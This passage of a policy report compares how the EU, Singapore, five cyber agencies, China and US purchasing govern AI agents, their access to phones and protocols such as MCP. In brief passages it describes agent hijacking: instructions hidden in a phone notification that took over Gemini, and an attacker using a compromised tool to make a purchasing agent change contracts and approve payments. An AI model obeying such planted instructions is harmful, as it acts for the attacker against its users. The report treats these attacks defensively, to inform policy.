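Large users could lose arguments too. In 2016 BITS, a banking technology group that is now part of the Bank Policy Institute, asked the TLS working group to keep an older method of exchanging keys. Banks used it to decrypt traffic inside their own networks and look for fraud or intruders, but a thief who stole a server's key could also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. The working group refused, so the banks couldn't weaken the standard for everyone else. The European standards body ETSI later published a variant that met the banks' needs.

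MCP has only partly made the same transition. Anthropic's employees still have a veto over it, whereas Netscape's engineers could argue for their preferred design in the IETF but had no veto over TLS. Anthropic's veto may rarely matter while the company and its rivals want the same improvements. It would matter more if, for example, the other maintainers wanted a security change that was easy for them but expensive for Anthropic to make in Claude.

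The maintainers could fix this without moving MCP to a slower formal body. Their governance rules name the programming language Python as a model for MCP's hierarchy. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up his role as "benevolent dictator for life" in 2018, and its developers now elect a five-member council, on which no more than two members may work for the same employer. NIST has no vote in AAIF, but it could ask for a similar limit before recommending MCP as anything more than an example.

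## What other governments have chosen

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open its system to rivals' agents. NIST has no such power and can only recommend a protocol for agents and hope that companies adopt it. Other governments have mostly published advice, as NIST does, but they also shape the market through what they buy.

### Android and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what the Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival AI assistants on Android. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. Google's assistant, Gemini, could operate other apps in the background and respond to a spoken wake word while the screen was off, but assistants that users installed themselves mostly could not. The Commission published draft measures in April and heard from AI companies and phone makers, as well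 as from Apple, which objected. It adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features. They let an assistant start when the user calls it, see what the user is doing, act in other apps, and use the phone's own computing power. Google must provide them free of charge and make them work as well for rivals as for Gemini, including on other manufacturers' Android phones.

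Google may limit five of the 11 features to assistants that pass a security check. These five let an assistant operate apps by imitating taps, send commands to apps, change phone settings, search data that apps have shared, and make suggestions without being asked. Any app can use the other six if the user consents. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), those six include a continuous feed from the microphone, the camera and the screen.

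Suppose a small French company makes an assistant that orders groceries. With the user's consent, it can listen for its wake word and read whatever is on the screen. To open the supermarket's app and fill a basket, it needs a certificate from Google or from an outside body that Google has approved. The assessment can take no more than four weeks and covers a limited list of questions, such as whether the assistant checks with the user before doing something irreversible and how well it withstands attacks on agents. Users can also waive the certificate requirement on their own phones.

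This gives the company a right of access but not an open standard. The Commission's explanation doesn't mention a shared protocol such as MCP and leaves the technical design to Google. The French company has to build for Android's interfaces and would have to start again for another phone system.

### Google's security objections

Google responded in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access to Android, and that the ruling removes this safeguard. In August, Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) objected in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that any app could get constant access to the microphone and screen, that scammers could persuade users to waive the certificate, and that outside bodies could certify assistants without Google's oversight.

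Google is right to worry about screen access. An app that can read the screen and connect to the internet can send out a user's bank balance without touching the banking app, so a security check only for assistants that act misses an easy way to steal data. The Commission relies on consent here and requires the same prompts that Google uses for its own services. The Hacker News notes that these are lighter than the prompts other companies' apps face now. Google can ask the Commission to add a feature to the restricted list if it shows good cause, and access to screen contents would be a sensible first request.

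The objection to the waiver is also persuasive. The permissions study that Apple cited supports the objection, and criminals already talk victims through changing their phone settings. The waiver protects a developer whom Google has unfairly refused, but it leaves the decision to someone who usually knows less than a certifier. A day's delay before the waiver took effect would make phone scams harder, if the Commission accepted it.

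Google's complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. Google writes the programme's terms, approves the certifiers and can remove them. It can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that cause severe and immediate harm. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, says Google can also revoke a certificate, but The Hacker News says it can only remove the certifier. Google's demand for the power to revoke certificates suggests that The Hacker News is right. There is also good reason to use outside certifiers, because the applicants compete with Google's Gemini.

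Twelve security specialists signed the August post. Several work for testing and certification laboratories, which might earn fees from such work. They supported Google's call for the Commission to consult security experts more closely, but they may not have shared every objection.

Researchers at the security company SafeBreach hijacked Gemini with instructions hidden in a phone notification, without needing a malicious app. Google fixed the problem on its servers in November 2025, before the researchers published their findings. The attack supports Google's warning about letting more assistants read notifications, but Google's control of both the phone and the assistant had not prevented the flaw.

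### What the Commission conceded

The April draft had no restricted features and no certification programme. It allowed only the outside vetting that Apple had called unworkable, and only for apps in Google's Play Store. The Commission therefore moved somewhat closer to Google's position on security, though Google says the final measures leave users exposed.

Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple and connected devices, in which the Commission said that the owner of an operating system could not choose who benefits from interoperability. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than watches and headphones. That would be a reasonable distinction, because a watch that displays a notification doesn't act on its contents.

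The final decision also relies more on outcomes than the draft did. The draft would have required Google to create or open a programming interface for rivals to register their wake words. The decision requires only that rivals be able to register them, which makes Google's compliance harder to check. The Commission also dropped the automatic publication of most of Google's progress reports, so rivals will have less information to help them spot problems.

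Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* quotes Google's competition director as saying the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". According to Macfarlanes, public reports suggest Google asked the court to suspend only a separate order to share search data, so its work on Android has to continue during the appeal. Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and provide almost all of the features by 1 August 2027. Fines for breaking the act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

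The Commission has also used ordinary competition law for the same purpose. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether blocking them was illegal. A company can therefore face demands to open its platform even where the Digital Markets Act doesn't settle whether it must.

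### Singapore's framework

Singapore chose detailed, voluntary guidance. It launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, two weeks after NIST asked for comments, and described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so companies that ignore it face no penalty under it.

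IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives MCP and Agent2Agent as examples of open protocols but doesn't require any. It cites the addition of OAuth 2.1 to MCP as progress on identity and warns against untrusted MCP servers.

IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and to issue and track all agent identities through one central system. It also says an agent should never have more authority than the person delegating to it. A company can follow this advice with open standards or with one supplier's product.

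IMDA also published a case study on OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill registry criminals attacked. IMDA advised companies to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and from computers that hold sensitive data, to tighten its permissive default settings, and to use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with access to everything. It didn't tell them to avoid the software, and its precautions would make as much sense for a closed agent with the same powers.

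One of the framework's company examples is the drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees. By default, MSD keeps the agents built into its suppliers' software inside each supplier's own products. It considers interoperability between them too immature, and suppliers may not have tested actions that cross between systems. MSD uses the boundaries between closed products as a security measure, but gives up some of the work that agents could do across them.

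Dayos, a software company, sorts requests to its IT department by risk. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is an example of outcome-based guidance because the limits depend on the harm a mistake could do, not on the protocol. But both companies were describing their own systems, and neither reported how often its agents made mistakes.

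### The five-country guidance

The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand were more cautious in their joint guidance, published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns against unrestricted access and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. For repetitive work, it suggests that they first consider other kinds of software or whether the task is needed at all.

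One of its scenarios shows why. To automate purchasing, a company gives an agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

The agencies let organisations choose their identity technology: a managed identity service, decentralised identifiers or a conventional certificate system. This recognition helps supporters of decentralised identifiers, which NIST's February concept paper hadn't listed. The agencies also recommend mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are with certificates.

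The guidance is much stricter about what may connect. Under it, an organisation should keep a registry of its agents and refuse any that isn't listed. It should also restrict agents to approved tools, including particular versions that it regularly checks. Even tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

An organisation can follow all of this advice while using MCP, but it can't let its agents pick tools freely from an open market. An organisation with 30 tools, each updated monthly, would also have 360 versions to review a year. A large bank could do this itself, but a small charity would probably rely on a supplier's approved list. As written, the advice favours neither open nor closed designs, but it may push organisations without security staff towards platforms that review tools for them.

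The agencies listed the "immaturity of relevant standards" among the factors that increase the risks. They limited what agents may do now instead of waiting for better standards. That protects organisations that follow the advice, but many will find it hard to accept, because an agent that may not handle sensitive data can't sort most people's email.

### China

China's government wants agents to spread quickly. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, called for AI applications such as agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state has more control over standards than the US government does. It approves each national standards project and assigns the work to a technical committee, whose members usually include companies, universities and state institutes. Most national standards are voluntary, but regulators can make them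 binding by citing them in rules.

Chinese developers have proposed open protocols that would give newcomers different degrees of freedom. The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers, so developers can create names for their own agents. In 2025, researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications proposed the Agent Collaboration Protocols, in which agents register with a service before others can find them.

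If the state adopted a protocol with registration, anyone might be free to implement it while the government decided who could run the registries. China already treats the web this way. Sites hosted in mainland China use the same open protocols as sites elsewhere, but they have to register with the authorities.

A government that directs a standard can also make its specification less open. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices would have to use a domestic security standard called WAPI. The government kept the standard's cipher secret and gave it only to selected Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. China postponed the requirement indefinitely in 2004 after the United States objected. This doesn't mean China will restrict its agent standards in the same way, but before relying on them, a foreign company would want to know who can obtain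 the full text and who can run a registry.

The hardest dispute so far has been over who can give an agent access to an app. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then limited its use in financial apps.

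Voluntary standards from Chinese industry associations favour app owners by calling for an agent to have permission from both the user and the app before it acts. The EU decision takes the opposite approach for certified assistants on Android. Apps can hide sensitive screens from these assistants, but Google doesn't have to let apps refuse automation altogether. In the Amazon case, the US appeals court also gave more weight to the user's permission. Requiring both permissions would stop some harmful agents, but would also let a shop or messaging service shut out every agent except its own.

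### What the US government buys

Government purchasing may matter more than government guidance if agencies can buy only from a few suppliers. A cloud service normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before a US agency uses it. FedRAMP checks the service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Companies have traditionally also needed a federal agency to sponsor them, which is easier for those that already have federal customers.

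In 2025, FedRAMP began testing a faster process that uses more automated checks and at first requires no sponsor. A small company can also run its agent on a large cloud platform that is already authorised and rely on many of its controls. This lowers the cost of entry but makes the company dependent on a larger one. FedRAMP's requirements favour large suppliers much more clearly than they favour closed ones, because a service can pass whether its interfaces are public or private.

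The largest AI contracts have also gone to large companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for national security work. Ten months later, two US agencies endorsed advice that organisations should keep agents away from sensitive tasks. The advice doesn't bind the Defense Department, but the contrast suggests that guidance alone won't determine how governments use agents.

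Civilian agencies received offers that small companies could hardly match. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered its assistant to the government for $1, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency. Such prices save public money at first but give suppliers time to become hard to replace. The government made a similar arrangement for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so it didn't choose only closed models.

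In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, for instance by securing the right to move their data and models and by asking for interoperability. Agencies had a practical reason to do so by February 2026, when President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of its models. A judge blocked the order in March, but some departments had already begun to switch.

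An agency whose tools connected through MCP could have kept those connections when it replaced the model, though it would still have had to rewrite instructions, repeat its security tests and retrain staff. OMB's policy could therefore do more for open protocols than NIST's guidance, but only if agencies wrote it into their contracts and checked that a second supplier's agent could use the same tools.

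### The choices compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Stance on open protocols | Who controls entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU decision on Android | Binds Google, which has appealed | Requires access to Android's features without naming a shared protocol | The user for six features. For the other five, Google and the certifiers it approves, unless the user waives the certificate |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Describes MCP and Agent2Agent but requires neither | Each organisation that uses agents |
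| Five-country guidance | Voluntary | Recommends mutual TLS and accepts several identity designs | Each organisation, through its registry and approved list of tools |
| China's agent standards | Mostly voluntary, though regulators can make them binding | Developers have proposed open protocols within a system that the state directs | App owners, and possibly registries |
| US federal purchasing | Binds agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | OMB asks for interoperability without naming a protocol | FedRAMP and the agency that buys |

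It is too early to tell from these choices whether open or closed agents are safer. Most of the choices are less than a year old, nobody has published incident rates under any of them, and Android's new features won't reach users until 2027. The governments also had different aims. The Commission mainly wanted competition, while the five cyber agencies wanted fewer break-ins, so each could achieve its own aim without achieving the other's.

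The Android decision may eventually provide the best evidence. If Google opens the features only in the EU, researchers could compare how often attackers hijack assistants on Android phones there and elsewhere. They would have to allow for differences in how people use their phones, and they would need incident reports from Google, the certifiers and the makers of rival assistants.
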